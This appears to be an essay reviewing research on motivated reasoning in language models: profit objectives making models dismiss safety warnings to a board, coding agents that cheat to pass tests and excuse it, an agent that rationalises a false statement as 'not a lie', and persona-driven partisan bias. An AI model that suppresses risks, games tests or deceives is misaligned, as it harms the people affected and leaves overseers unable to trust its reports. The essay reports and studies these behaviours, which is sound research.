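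| | No objective | Profit | Profit, balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Recognised the risk but used financial reasons to dismiss it | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Change in the share of responses that accepted the reassurance | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

The models' reasoning mentioned the risk in more than 99% of cases, whatever the objective. The difference was in how they used financial arguments, which can support either side because accidents are expensive too. With no objective, the reasoning used such arguments in favour of telling the board in 56% of cases and to dismiss the risk in 24%. With the profit objective, these figures were 46% and 36%.

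The models also rated the same warning signs as less serious when they had a profit objective. Without one, they almost never gave the lowest rating. According to So, this shows that the objective changed how the models perceived the risk, not just what they chose to do about it. But the ratings are still self-reports. The form, as So acknowledges, didn't say whether "severity" meant danger to people or harm to the business, and a model told to pursue profit could reasonably have assumed it meant harm to the business. The recommendations to the board avoid that ambiguity, which is why So relies on them more.

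*Read, Then Shade?* (2026) addresses the same difficulty with a vision experiment. A model sees a red circle above a numbered line and has to report its position to someone else, sometimes with a stated payoff for reporting a number that is too high or too low. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask where the circle is without mentioning a payoff. If the model answers correctly there, a wrong report under the payoff can't be due to an inability to locate the circle. But the correct answer doesn't show what the model saw when it gave the wrong report. The profit experiment has the same limitation. The answers from models given no objective show that a more serious reading was possible, but not that the other models privately reached it.

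### Whether the models were just following instructions

One objection is that the models were told to put profit first and did so. In reply, So argues that companies giving such an instruction don't want their safety warnings suppressed. That may be true, but it only shows that obedience can be harmful. A more relevant follow-up experiment with four models removed the remarks about good judgement and compared different objectives. A profit objective made models accept the reassuring explanation 8.3 points more often, while an equally forceful safety objective changed this by only 0.6 points. According to So, the safety objective should also have had an effect if the models were just following whatever direction they got.

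This argument isn't decisive, because models may already put safety first when given no objective, in which case telling them to do so would change little. Telling models to use "sound business judgment", without asking for profit, also raised acceptance by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the profit objective did. An objective that combined profit with safety raised it by 6.4 points, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the effect may therefore come from any reminder that the model is working for a business, since such a reminder might suggest that managers don't normally report every odd figure to the board.

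The results also differed greatly between models. The profit objective increased acceptance by more than 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3. These are 2025 models or their close relatives, so the averages are weak evidence about the newest systems.

In a small follow-up, more reasoning seemed to reduce the effect on o4-mini, which was about 20 points at low and default reasoning effort but only 3 points at high effort. This is the opposite of what Kunda's conjecture about extra effort would suggest. However, So ran only ten trials for each combination of conditions and calls the result preliminary.

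Clearer instructions can also make a large difference. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents whose written specification conflicted with a test of their code. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told which mattered more. The other five cheated to pass the test in 88% of the comparable trials. They justified this by calling the tests "the source of truth" or by treating the ban on cheating as a rule for normal cases. When the researchers added a sentence saying which goal had priority, no model cheated in 280 trials, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

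The five models had conflicting instructions and chose the goal that someone was measuring. Their excuses look like motivated reasoning, but they stopped cheating as soon as the instructions were unambiguous, so they didn't favour passing the test in all circumstances. Howe and Carroll's models, by contrast, often disobeyed explicit principles after training had rewarded the opposite choice.

Other agents seem to look for an interpretation under which they have broken no rule. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to complete a task while being honest and keeping confidences. In one case, Alice and Carol had each privately refused to work with Bob, who could do only one of the jobs. To keep their refusals secret, an agent might say that Alice was well suited to the other job. One agent recognised in its reasoning that its statement was false, then argued that "it's not a lie". Its reasoning resembles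 that of Kunda's participants, who needed a respectable case for what they wanted to believe. The agent, though, needed to justify saying something false about Alice rather than believing it, and did so by changing what counted as a lie.

The reasoning was more mixed among agents that misled someone without making an outright false claim. In about half of these runs, the agent talked itself into accepting the misleading statement, sometimes by answering a different question from the one it started with. Most of the others either raised no objection or admitted the problem and went ahead. Those that admitted the problem are the clearer examples of obedience, because they put the task first without pretending that honesty allowed it.

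### Political roles

Some researchers give a model an identity instead of an objective, for example by telling it to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of eight models with such roles on two tasks from research on people. One task was to distinguish true headlines from false ones, and the roles made models up to 9% worse at it.

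The other task was to interpret numerical evidence, including figures about gun control. In the largest effect the researchers found, models given a political role were 90% more likely to get the right answer when it suited their assigned politics. For example, a model that was right 40% of the time when the answer went against its assigned politics would be right 76% of the time when the answer suited them.

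Prompts designed to reduce the bias were largely ineffective. Lord, Lepper and Preston found much the same when they told people to be fair. But the explanation may be different for a model, because it has been told both to play a partisan and to be impartial. If real partisans don't judge every figure impartially, the model can't do so and still play one convincingly.

For this reason, the persona results are weak evidence that the models' own reasoning is biased. A model that reads the figures correctly without a role and wrongly with one may be imitating a partisan. The same doubt applies to the participants who played the green cab company's lawyer. The result still matters to anyone who relies on such a model for facts, and it would be more worrying if the model kept misreading the figures after being told to drop the role.

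### Repeating human studies without a role

Models with no assigned role often don't reproduce the human pattern of motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, January 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. The original studies had 8,558 participants, and the models gave 3,574 sets of responses. Two of the researchers, James Druckman and Daniel Molden, had previously reviewed research on motivated reasoning in people.

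One of the original studies asked Americans about a 2007 energy law. Some participants learned where the parties stood and expected to justify their party loyalty, which gave them a directional goal. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to give them an accuracy goal. The directional group moved towards their party's position, but the accuracy group gave much the same opinions as people with neither goal. The other studies covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

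Pate and colleagues checked whether the versions of a study that produced more support among people also did so among models. They used a correlation that is 1 if people and the model rank the versions in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. Ten models and four studies gave 40 possible comparisons, but in 18 the model left too many questions unanswered. Of the remaining 22, only three showed statistically significant agreement. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, meaning that the model and people agreed on the order of about three-quarters of the pairs of versions, ignoring ties.

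The models didn't judge arguments as people do either. Their ratings of argument strength matched human ratings moderately well in one study and hardly at all in another. Pate and colleagues conclude that models that aren't given a role may not be suitable substitutes for people in research on motivated reasoning.

A low correlation means only that the different versions affected models and people differently, not that the models reasoned without bias. The comparison wouldn't detect a strong bias in a model if that bias stayed the same in every version. Where the original studies reported results by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats because models tend to lean left. But giving left-leaning answers isn't the same as being loyal to a party.

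The models may also have had no party loyalty for the instruction to strengthen. Telling a Democrat that she will have to justify her party loyalty works because she has a party, but a model with no assigned role may not have one. That would explain why the persona study found partisan bias and this one mostly didn't, but there is some evidence against it. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic details in the study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, and they report that this supported their main finding. The two projects used different tasks and measures, so a fair comparison would give the same models the same questions, with and without a political role.
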